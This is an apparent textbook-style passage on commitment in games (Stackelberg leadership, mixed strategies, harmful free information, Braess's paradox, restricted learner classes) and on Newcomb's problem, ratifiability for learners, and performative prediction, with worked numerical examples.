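The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg had described a similar advantage in markets in 1934. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one commits to producing 6 before the other chooses, the other earns most by producing 3. The price is then 3, so the firm that committed earns 18 and the other earns 9.

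In a Stackelberg model, the leader commits to a policy π, and the follower sees it and picks a best response, BR(π). In the notation used earlier for equilibrium, the leader chooses π to maximise u(π, BR(π)).

Unlike a policy in a Nash equilibrium, the leader's choice is usually not a best response to what the other side does. Once the second firm has settled on 3, the first would earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) therefore requires a commitment that the leader can't go back on.

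### Seen, believed and irreversible

A constraint helps in these examples only if the other side learns of it before choosing. An agent that secretly gives up Top gets 1 instead of 2, because the other side still expects Top and plays Left.

The other side must also believe that the agent is constrained. If the agent merely announces that it will play Bottom, it can still switch to Top and get 4 when the other side responds with Right. The other side can foresee this, so it should ignore the announcement and play Left.

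A constraint is therefore believable only if the agent can't reverse it, or would lose by doing so. The forfeit on Top must be more than 1, because the agent would gain 1 by switching. The same goes for a bet like the house buyer's. If the third party is a friend who will return the money, a seller who knows about the friendship has no reason to give in.

Even a commitment that meets all these conditions may achieve nothing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes games in which players can first give up some of their actions, and notes that no such one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, if one player gives up defecting, the other gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. The players would need conditional commitments, such as "I cooperate if you are bound to cooperate too". These can require them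 to reveal their strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical.

A player can sometimes gain by committing to refuse. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) studies a proposer who puts forward policies and a responder who approves or rejects them, sometimes without being informed about them. In some equilibria, an uninformed responder approves part of the time. She would do better if she could commit to rejecting proposals whenever she is uninformed, because the proposer would then moderate his proposals more often. In some examples the proposer also gains, because her commitment curbs his temptation to cherry-pick.

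### Committing to a mixture

The agent in the Top-Bottom game can do better still by committing to a random choice. Suppose it commits to playing Top with probability p, and the other side sees p but not the outcome. The other side gets p from playing Left and 1 − p from playing Right, so it plays Right whenever p is below 1/2. The agent then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so it wants p as high as possible without making the other side switch to Left.

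At p = 1/2 the other side is indifferent. If it breaks the tie in the agent's favour, the agent gets 3.5, more than the 2 it gets by committing to Top or the 3 it gets by committing to Bottom. The agent strictly gains by randomising here, which it never needs to do in a fixed environment.

If the other side breaks the tie with Left, the agent gets only 1.5. The agent can avoid the tie by playing Top 49% of the time, which earns 3.49. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that such fragility is typical. If the payoffs of a two-player game are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the agent's best commitment is either a single action to which the other side has only one best response, or a mixture to which the other side has another best response that is worse for the agent. Zero-sum games are an exception, since any two responses that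 are equally good for the other side are equally good for the agent.

Moving slightly away from the tie still leaves some risk. When the agent plays Top 49% of the time, the other side loses only 0.02 by mistakenly choosing Left, but the agent loses 2. If the agent plays Top 40% of the time, the other side loses 0.2 by making the same mistake, and the agent still gets 3.4 when the other side responds correctly. Accepting this lower payoff seems sensible against an opponent who may be careless. Bulinski and colleagues likewise recommend that leaders allow for responses that are slightly worse than the follower's best.

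The inspection game from earlier shows how much a player can gain by committing to a visible mixture. In equilibrium, the firm inspects with probability 0.4, the worker shirks with probability 0.2, and the firm earns 6. Suppose instead that the firm can commit to an inspection rate that the worker sees. At a rate of 0.45, the worker gets 5.5 from shirking and 6 from working, so the worker never shirks and the firm earns 9.1. By lowering the rate towards 0.4, the firm can get as close as it likes to 9.2. It inspects only slightly more often than before, and almost all of its gain comes from the worker no longer shirking.

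Showing someone a probability is harder than showing them an action. The worker learns little from a single inspection about how often the firm inspects, so they need a long record or some way to check how the firm decides. The other side must also not see the result of each draw before responding. In the Top-Bottom game with an even mixture, an opponent who saw the result would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the agent would average only 2.5. The agent must also follow the draw, even though it would prefer to play Top whenever the draw selects Bottom.

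### When the right to commit cannot hurt

Committing to a single action can be worse than not committing. In the two-door game, for example, the agent does worse if it has to reveal its guess to a hostile placer. It loses nothing by committing to its equilibrium mixture, a fair coin toss.

The same is true of two-player games in general. The leader can commit to its policy from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium policy is a best response to it. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) concludes that a leader who can commit to mixtures can always get at least its payoff in its favourite Nash equilibrium, assuming the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

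von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a result that covers ties as well. They allow the follower to choose any best response and compare the whole set of payoffs the leader might get in equilibrium with its payoffs in the simultaneous game. As a set, the leader's payoffs are at least as high as its Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs. The lowest is no worse than the leader's lowest Nash payoff, and the highest is at least as good as its highest correlated equilibrium payoff. In the game of chicken described earlier, a driver who commits to going straight gets 7, compared with 5 in the correlated equilibrium with a mediator.

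A leader may also be able to commit to payments, as in the model in *Computing Optimal Commitments*. In the Top-Bottom game, the agent could commit to playing Top and to paying the other side 1 for playing Right. This payment would be just enough to make the other side willing to play Right, and the agent would get 4 − 1 = 3, the same as it gets by deleting Top.

### Information that harms its owner

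Free information can hurt for a similar reason. For example, a farmer has a crop that will be worth 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The farmer dislikes risk and values an income at its square root. Without insurance, the farmer's expected utility is (10 + 0)/2 = 5. An insurer offers to pay 100 if the crop fails, for a premium of 50, so it breaks even on average. If the farmer accepts, their income is 50 either way, and their utility is about 7.07.

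Now suppose a free test tells the farmer in advance whether the crop will fail.

| The farmer's situation | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| No test exists | 7.07 |
| The farmer has the test, and the insurer doesn't know | 8.54 |
| The farmer has the test, and the insurer knows | 5 |

If the insurer doesn't know about the test, the farmer buys insurance only when the crop is going to fail, and gains at the insurer's expense. An insurer that knows about the test expects only farmers with failing crops to buy, so it would need a premium of 100 to break even. Insurance at that price is worthless. The farmer would then be better off if the test didn't exist. Refusing to take the test helps only if the farmer can prove to the insurer that they haven't taken it.

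The farmer can still ignore the test result, but can no longer buy insurance for 50. The usual argument for free information, that the agent can ignore it, therefore doesn't show that the farmer is no worse off.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines a community of identical people who could pay an outsider to tell everyone at the same time which future state will occur. He concludes that they should pay nothing if they can only trade what they already have and can't use the news to produce more.

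When people's fortunes differ, such news can do harm. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and a neighbour's land does the opposite. If wet and dry years are equally likely, both gain by agreeing to share the harvest, which guarantees each of them 50. If a reliable forecast arrives before they agree, the one expecting the good harvest will refuse to share. Each farmer's expected utility before the forecast falls from 7.07 to 5, although the forecast does not change the total harvest. Either farmer would still have liked to receive the forecast secretly.

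The result can change if people can act on the news, for instance by planting something else. In *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but also limits their ability to trade risks with each other. When trading risks would have protected them better, accurate public information leaves society worse off even if it costs nothing.

### When more cannot hurt

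Free information amounts to having more policies to choose from, so it is safe under the same conditions as extra options, as long as the other side learns nothing new about the state of the world.

Gaining an option or information is safe if the other side doesn't know about it, because the other side's behaviour then stays the same and the agent is effectively in a fixed environment. The farmer with the secret test is an example.

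In a zero-sum game, gaining options or information can't hurt an agent, even if its opponent knows about the gain. The agent's guaranteed payoff is the most it can secure against the worst response, and adding policies can't lower this maximum. By the minimax theorem, the agent's equilibrium payoff equals its guaranteed payoff, so it can't fall either.

An agent that moves first is also safe if it can commit to a whole policy, including how it will use what it learns. It can commit to its old policy and get the same response as before. A farmer does this by signing the insurance contract before taking the test.

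If both sides always receive the same payoff, adding policies can't lower the payoff of the best equilibrium. The pair of policies with the highest shared payoff is an equilibrium, since neither side can improve on it. But the two sides may fail to find that pair. For example, two people trying to meet could do worse with a hundred possible meeting places than with one.

Outside these cases, an extra option may harm everyone who receives it. In Braess's paradox, adding a road slows all the traffic. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes, each with a fixed stretch of 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 drivers using it. They split evenly, and each trip takes 65 minutes. Then a new link, which takes no time to cross, lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both fixed ones. A narrow stretch never takes more than 40 minutes, so every driver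 uses both, and each trip takes 80 minutes. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have observed the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

### Learners with restricted policies

In machine learning, a system's options are the models or policies it can learn. A richer class contains everything in a smaller one and more, so with unlimited data it can't do worse in a fixed environment. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that a richer class can do worse when the environment responds.

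The Top-Bottom game shows how having fewer options can help. Suppose a learner can play Top with any probability up to a limit that the other side knows. Top is always better for the learner, so in equilibrium it plays Top as often as the limit allows.

| Highest allowed probability of Top | Other side's response | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 2 |
| 0.75 | Left | 1.75 |
| 0.51 | Left | 1.51 |
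| 0.49 | Right | 3.49 |
| 0 | Right | 3 |

A mild restriction only makes things worse. The learner gains when the limit drops below 1/2, and further restrictions then reduce its payoff again.

Handina and Mazumdar chain together 50 similar games. In each state, the learner has one action it always prefers, and the environment decides whether play stays there or moves to the next state. Later states are better for the learner. The environment moves on only if the learner's probability of choosing its preferred action is below a threshold, and the thresholds fall from state to state. A learner therefore gets further along the chain when its policies are closer to a coin toss. As the learner's policy class shrinks, its equilibrium payoff generally rises, though it sometimes falls.

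They also prove a general theorem for games with continuous choices, convex losses and a single equilibrium. If some joint change would help the learner without hurting the environment, then restricting the learner to some smaller class of models gives a better equilibrium. The learner is already optimising at the original equilibrium, so a small move away from it barely raises the learner's loss if the environment stays fixed. The environment's response changes that loss roughly in proportion to the size of the move, so a small enough move in the right direction lowers the loss overall. Removing the models that would lead the learner back to the original equilibrium has the same effect as committing to the new choice.

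When choices have several dimensions, the learner may be able to influence only the parts of the environment's behaviour that don't affect the learner's loss. The proof overlooks this case, in which no restriction helps, even if a joint change would benefit both sides. The theorem also needs the condition that the environment's response to the learner affects the learner's loss.

In another of their examples, the environment is people's data. A learner predicts an outcome from features that people report. Before it fits a model, everyone shifts their reported features by the same amount to raise the average prediction. If the learner can only fit a linear model, a large shift backfires because the learner gives the features less weight. People therefore choose a shift of 1, and the learner's average squared error is 0.5, in units where the true weights have length 1. If the learner can also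 use one bump-shaped feature, people choose a shift of about 3.4 and the error rises to about 0.78. The richer model still has a lower error at any given shift. At 3.4, the linear model's error would be 0.92, but people facing a linear model would not choose that shift. By the same formulas, the richer model also leaves people worse off, because the average prediction falls from 0.5 to about 0.23.

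Elsewhere in the paper, people add noise to their data if the learner uses features that they consider off limits. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the error rate is 20% with the permitted features alone and zero with all the features. If noise makes up half the data, a learner that uses every feature is wrong 25% of the time, so it would do better with only the permitted ones. But choosing to ignore the forbidden features isn't enough. Once people reported honestly, the learner would do better by using those features again, so it has to be unable to use them.

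Handina and Mazumdar confirm that a richer class never hurts in a fixed environment or when the learner leads, and extend this result to zero-sum games. In other settings, they suggest treating the choice of class as a strategic move. Finding a good restriction may require knowing the environment's losses, so they also give a method that tries each class repeatedly and drops those with clearly worse equilibria. Its guarantee assumes that both sides learn by a particular gradient method, but a cunning opponent may use another.

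### Later work on learners and responses

A strategic response can also make learning easier. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers when the people being classified change their features in response. It measures a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Some classes with infinite VC dimension, which cannot be learned from any amount of data, have a VC dimension of 0 once people respond. The benefit is limited, because a VC dimension of 0 means that all the classifiers in the class give the same labels, so the learner has nothing to choose between.

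In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) ask whether better predictions lead to better results against an opponent. In their main example, a ranger predicts where elephants will be and commits to a patrol plan, while poachers see both the plan and the elephants' true locations. They tested this game with GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park, and a similar one with passenger numbers from 123 subway stations in Manhattan. They trained one model only for accuracy, and another by alternating between accuracy and the defender's payoff.

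| | Prediction error | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants, trained for accuracy | 0.110 | −0.831 |
| Elephants, alternating training | 0.458 | −0.173 |
| Subway, trained for accuracy | 0.409 | −13.61 |
| Subway, alternating training | 0.736 | −12.58 |

The less accurate predictions gave better results in both games because the second model's training discouraged the errors that mattered most for the patrols. The ranger doesn't benefit from ignorance itself, because the ranger leads and could choose the best possible commitment if the elephants' true locations were known. Lone decision makers face the same issue, since a small error can reverse the ranking of two options while a larger error elsewhere does no damage.

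Handina and colleagues also prove that in some games an agent does better with a false prediction than with a true one. This can happen only if the agent doesn't already make the best commitment, for example because it plays its part of a Nash equilibrium. In the Top-Bottom game, an agent that wrongly thinks Bottom has the higher payoff will play Bottom. An opponent who sees this plays Right, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2, just as it would if it couldn't play Top.

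*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) compares language models that advise different shares of the players in a game, though this is less directly relevant to restriction. Models with larger shares do worse in a prisoner's dilemma and better in a game that rewards joining the majority.

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight language models play each other in five games. Parameter count correlated only weakly with payoff (0.37). In chicken, one model with 8 billion parameters didn't swerve in 96% of rounds and scored 69.6 out of 100. A model from the same family with 3 billion parameters always swerved and had the highest score, 87.5. But a smaller model isn't a larger one with some policies removed. The players also didn't know which model they faced, so the smaller model's success can't have come from opponents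 seeing its limits and responding to them.

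## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

In the Stackelberg model, the follower observes the agent's commitment and then responds. Other environments respond to a prediction of the agent's policy. By the time the agent acts, it may be too late to change the prediction, but agents with different policies will have faced different predictions. Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do in this position, and most of their argument concerns a single example.

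### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box, or it can take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

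| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right with probability p whichever option the agent takes, the agent can expect 1,000,000p dollars from taking one box and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars from taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when p is more than 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than a coin toss. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

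But taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an argument in which a friend has looked inside the opaque box and, whatever she saw, would advise the agent to take both.

The student who thought studying was pointless also argued from dominance, and went wrong because studying changes the odds of passing. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence of what is in the box but can't change it.

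*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the answer is obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory uses Jeffrey's formula, which weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act. In effect, the agent should pick the option it would be most pleased to learn it had picked. In Newcomb's problem, learning that it had taken one box would be very good news, so it should take one box. Evidential theorists add that only people who take one box can expect to end up rich.

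According to causal decision theory, an agent should aim to bring about good outcomes, and good news does not matter unless the act helps to cause what is good. Supporters have several formulas for this, one of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces to Robert Stalnaker. He proposed replacing the probability of the state given the act with the probability that the state *would* hold if the agent performed the act. David Lewis instead used a formula like Savage's in which the states are dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. These hypotheses resemble the columns in the redrawn exam table.

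Schwarz's *IDT again* sets out two relevant hypotheses in Newcomb's problem, that the box is full and that it is empty. If the agent thinks it is full with probability x, taking one box is worth 1,000,000x and taking both is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, so taking both is better for every x.

Causal theorists accept that people who take one box end up richer. They reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that an agent who finds a million in the opaque box would have done better by taking both.

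Some evidential decision theorists think their theory also recommends taking both boxes. Ellery Eells argued that whatever lets the predictor foresee the choice must influence it through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has the evidence they provide about the box's contents, and learns nothing more from its choice.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks whether deliberation would bring an agent to that point. In a model by Brian Skyrms, the agent leans towards whichever option currently looks better. The surer it becomes of what it will do, the less evidence its choice gives about what is in the box. As an undecided agent starts to lean towards one box, the probability of the million if it takes one box therefore gets closer to the probability if it takes both. When the difference has shrunk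 to 0.001, the extra chance of a million is worth exactly the $1,000 the agent would give up, and the agent stops there, almost certain to take one box.

Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and gets plausible models in which deliberation leads the agent to take both boxes. He accepts that the two theories can still conflict when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective.

### Choosing a policy in advance

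Schwarz noticed when teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates that not everyone who takes one box is an evidential theorist. If both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, taking one box is no longer good news about anything, so evidential theory recommends taking both. Many of the students who favoured one box in the original problem still favoured it here. They argued that committing to one box makes the predictor likely to put the million there.

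This is an argument for choosing a whole policy in advance. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe this as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to before it faced the problem. If the predictor is 75% accurate, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. People who reason this way think policies are the right thing to evaluate because the predictor responds to them.

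Schwarz, who would take both boxes himself, thinks it is uncontroversial that an agent should bind itself to taking one box if it can do so before the prediction. Binding would cause the predictor to put the million in the box, so causal theorists can recommend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar compromise, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it when the time comes. The remaining dispute is about what an agent should do if it faces the boxes without having bound itself.

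How far in advance the agent chooses also matters. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment the agent makes later can influence that forecast, so a causal theorist will recommend taking both boxes however early in life the agent considers the question. An evidential theorist will still prefer a policy of taking only one.

Other theories don't require an earlier moment of choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky represents the agent as a computation whose result is correlated with the results of other computations, such as the predictor's, so the agent takes one box.

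A causal theorist might take one box without changing theories. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an agent that thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should value taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both. Any probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation is enough to favour one box, provided a simulated agent would care about the real agent's winnings.

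The same approach can work for less accurate predictors. A 75% accurate predictor might toss a coin, then fill the box at random on heads and simulate the agent on tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being the simulation, but it should take one box either way. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to any environment that responds smoothly enough to the agent's policy, whether or not it runs simulations. They also show that no reasonable beliefs of this kind always work if the response can jump.

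### A predictor as a player who moves second

If the predictor is never wrong, the agent's payoffs are the same as in a game where the agent chooses first and another player sees the choice before filling the opaque box or leaving it empty. In that game, the agent gets $1,000,000 for taking only the opaque box and $1,000 for taking both. A perfect predictor therefore acts like a Stackelberg follower who wants the contents of the box to match the agent's choice.

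Similarly, Wolpert and Benford's analysis contains no time variable, so it gives the same results even if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice, by looking at what the agent did.

Causal theorists think the two situations call for different choices. Taking one box causes the other player to put the million in the box when that player moves second, but not when the predictor has already moved. In that case, even if the prediction is certain to be right, an agent that took one box would have been $1,000 richer if it had taken both. Each policy leads to the same payoffs in both situations, so the payoffs can't settle this disagreement.

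### Wolpert and Benford's argument

Wolpert and Benford think there is no real conflict between dominance and expected utility, because the two recommendations assume different probabilities. Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's guess. Someone they call Fearful writes the joint probability as

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y).

The predictor's accuracy fixes P(g | y), and the agent sets P(y). The agent should then take one box, if the predictor is accurate enough. Someone they call Realist writes

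P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g).

Here the agent sets P(y), the predictor sets P(g), and neither depends on the other. The agent should then take both boxes.

The two descriptions can't both be true of a reliable predictor. Suppose Realist is right, and the predictor guesses "both" with probability r whatever the agent does. It then predicts correctly with probability r for agents who take both boxes, and with probability 1 − r for agents who take one. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.9.

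Now suppose the predictor really is right 90% of the time about either choice, and the agent decides by tossing a fair coin. The joint probabilities are:

| | Predictor guessed one box | Predictor guessed both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The agent takes both boxes with probability 0.9 when the guess was "both" and 0.1 when it was "one". Its choice therefore depends statistically on the guess, and the predictor must somehow have foreseen the coin toss. Because the predictor's accuracy is fixed, the agent can no longer make its choice independent of the prediction.

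Wolpert and Benford prove that this happens at any fixed accuracy above 1/2, unless the agent is certain to make one particular choice. In that case the choice and the guess are trivially independent, but the agent's choice determines the probability of each guess, which Realist said the predictor sets. They conclude that Newcomb's problem is badly posed. The answer is clear once someone specifies which of the two games the agent is playing.

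Their argument refutes anyone who says both that the predictor is 90% accurate and that the agent's choice is statistically independent of the prediction. But causal theorists needn't say both, because, as Huttegger points out, they don't deny that taking one box is evidence that the million is there. A causal theorist can accept all the numbers in the table above. She will add up the first column to get a probability of 0.5 that the box is full, and value taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

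A causal decision theorist ignores the conditional probabilities because she wants to know what each act would bring about. One way to express this is to treat the act as an intervention, an outside change that sets the agent's choice and cuts it off from its usual causes. Schwarz explains that in Newcomb's problem the million is likely given that the agent takes one box, but an intervention to take one box leaves its probability unchanged. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, warns that this independence isn't guaranteed if the agent has "exotic evidence" about things causally downstream of its choice.

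An evidential theorist and a causal theorist can agree on the joint distribution and still disagree about which probabilities should guide the choice. Wolpert and Benford regard it as a strength that their argument doesn't depend on any view of causation, but that is also why it doesn't resolve this disagreement.

### Ratifiable policies

A causal decision theorist's probability that the opaque box is full depends on what the theorist expects to do. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, an agent sure that it will take both boxes thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.1, so taking only that box is worth $100,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. An agent sure that it will take only the opaque box thinks the probability is 0.9, so taking one is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more in either case, so the first agent is content with its decision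 but the second would rather change its mind.

A policy is ratifiable if its actions are still best when the environment's response to that policy is held fixed. Of the two choices here, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents should choose only ratifiable policies. Schwarz has assumed that causal theorists should accept a condition of this kind. He has since found decision problems where no act meets the condition and no state of indecision is stable, and he isn't sure what to say about them.

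Bell and colleagues study ratifiability in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, which are Markov decision processes where the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on its action. For a policy π, let q_π(a | s) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, while the environment responds to π throughout. The policy is ratifiable if, in each state, every action it might take has the highest q_π of any action available there.

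In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. If the agent takes one box with probability q, the opaque box is full with probability q. With the usual sums of money,

- taking one box is worth 1,000,000q,
- taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, and
- the policy as a whole is worth 1,000 + 999,000q.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns $1,000,000. But under any policy, taking both boxes is worth more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns $1,000. The Bellman equation fails here because it assumes that every action an optimal policy takes is best in its state.

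In another of their examples, Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the traveller is more likely to be in Damascus, Aleppo is safer, and vice versa, so only a fair coin toss is ratifiable. It is also the best policy, with an expected value of 5. The problem is much like guessing between the two doors when a hostile placer knows the agent's probabilities.

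Suppose dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the traveller goes there with probability q, Damascus is worth 10q and Aleppo is worth 10(1 − q) + 5q. The two values are equal at q = 2/3, which is again both the only ratifiable policy and the best one.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment is continuous, meaning that its response doesn't jump when the policy changes slightly. To prove this for one state and two actions, let D(q) be how much more the first action is worth than the second when the agent uses the first with probability q.

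- If D(1) is zero or more, always using the first action is ratifiable.
- If D(0) is zero or less, always using the second is ratifiable.
- Otherwise D is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, and at that q both actions are equally good.

For more states and actions, Bell and colleagues rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which does the same job in many dimensions.

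### What value-based learners settle on

A value-based learner estimates how much each action is worth in each state, updates these estimates from experience, and increasingly favours the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose such a learner never completely stops trying other actions, and its policy settles. The environment's response then settles too, so the estimates approach the true values under that response. If the learner were still using an action that was worse than some alternative, the alternative would eventually have the higher estimate, and the learner would switch to it. Its policy can therefore settle only if it is ratifiable.

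In Newcomb's problem, such a learner can only settle on taking both boxes. Whenever it compares the two actions, taking both pays $1,000 more on average, and it can't tell from this comparison that its own tendency to take both is why the opaque box is usually empty. The algorithms that kept pressing the button in Alexander and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem.

A learner that stops exploring has to meet only the weaker condition that the actions it still uses are equally good. Always taking one box meets it, because that policy uses only one action, so a learner that gave up on taking both boxes early enough could go on earning $1,000,000 a round. That would be luck, since every other deterministic policy also meets the condition, however bad it is.

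A learner may not find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An epsilon-greedy learner, a common type, picks the action with the highest estimated payoff except for occasional random trials, which become rarer over time. It can't settle in Death in Damascus, because it is always nearly certain to go to one particular city. Even if it visits both cities equally often in the long run, Death almost always predicts the right one. The learner's average payoff therefore falls towards 0, whereas tossing a coin would earn it an average of 5.

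A softmax learner can do better because its probabilities change smoothly with its estimates. In simulations of the version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, softmax learners reliably found the ratifiable policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem where softmax learners fail. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action equally often, but a learner that gets close to it tends to move away again. Bell and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

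Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a learner can also keep changing its policy forever in a simpler game. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each action with the same probability as the agent does. The agent values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −10. In five simulated runs, an epsilon-greedy learner kept switching its favourite action, and stayed with each one for longer and longer.

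An agent can avoid these difficulties by learning the value of whole policies instead of actions. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite found that such learners usually converge to the best of the policies they consider, which in Newcomb's problem is to take one box. This approach is hard in practice because there are far more policies than actions.

### Predictions that change what they predict

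In machine learning, the agent is often the predictor. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The data may change because people respond strategically, as in some of Handina and Mazumdar's examples, or for any other reason.

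The bank might look for either of two properties in a model. A model is performatively *stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that this model produces. It is performatively *optimal* if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality can't be refuted by the data it induces. Stability is the counterpart of ratifiability. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares stable models to Nash equilibria and optimal ones to the choices of a Stackelberg leader.

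For example, a firm makes x units of a product at a cost of x²/2 and sells each one at a price z, so its payoff is xz − x²/2. The product is more useful when more people have it, so the price is z = 1 + 0.25x.

Suppose the firm treats the current price z as fixed. Its best output x then equals z. If it starts with no output, the price is 1, so it makes 1 unit. The price rises to 1.25, so the firm makes 1.25 units, then 1.3125. Each step removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 4/3, where both output and price settle. The firm's payoff there is 16/9 − 8/9 = 8/9.

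If the firm anticipates how the price will respond, it substitutes 1 + 0.25x for z and maximises x − x²/4, which gives a best output of 2.

| | Output | Price | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting repeatedly | 4/3 | 4/3 | 8/9 |
| Anticipating the response | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The better choice, an output of 2, isn't stable. The price at that output is 1.5, and a firm that thought the price was fixed would cut its output to 1.5, expecting a payoff of 1.125. But the price would then fall to 1.375, and the firm would get only about 0.94. Further adjustments would bring its payoff back down to 8/9.

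### When retraining works

Repeated adjustment corresponds to the common practice of retraining a model on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves. In the firm's case, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25.

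The condition is tight. If the price instead falls with output, so that z = 1 − x, the ratio is exactly 1. A firm that starts with no output sees a price of 1 and makes 1 unit. The price then drops to 0, so the firm stops producing, and its output alternates between 1 and 0 forever. An output of 1/2 would be stable, but the firm never reaches it.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. If the original firm can make at most 2 units, L is 2 and the bound is 1, compared with an actual distance of 2/3.

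Being close in this sense doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the price is z = 0.75x, so nobody will pay anything for the product until some people have it. The firm's payoff is then x²/4, which grows with output. But a firm that treats the price as fixed reduces its output by a quarter each time and ends up at 0, the worst possible choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar example, in which methods that look for stable models converge to the one with the highest loss.

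Even so, most research has aimed at stability. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) explains that finding an optimal model requires much stricter conditions than finding a stable one. The firm, for example, can retrain without knowing how the price responds, but it needs to know this to anticipate the price.

Finding a stable model can be hard. Anagnostides and colleagues study losses of the same form as the firm's, but with many variables instead of one. Once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium, so probably no efficient method exists. This is true even when the data respond linearly.

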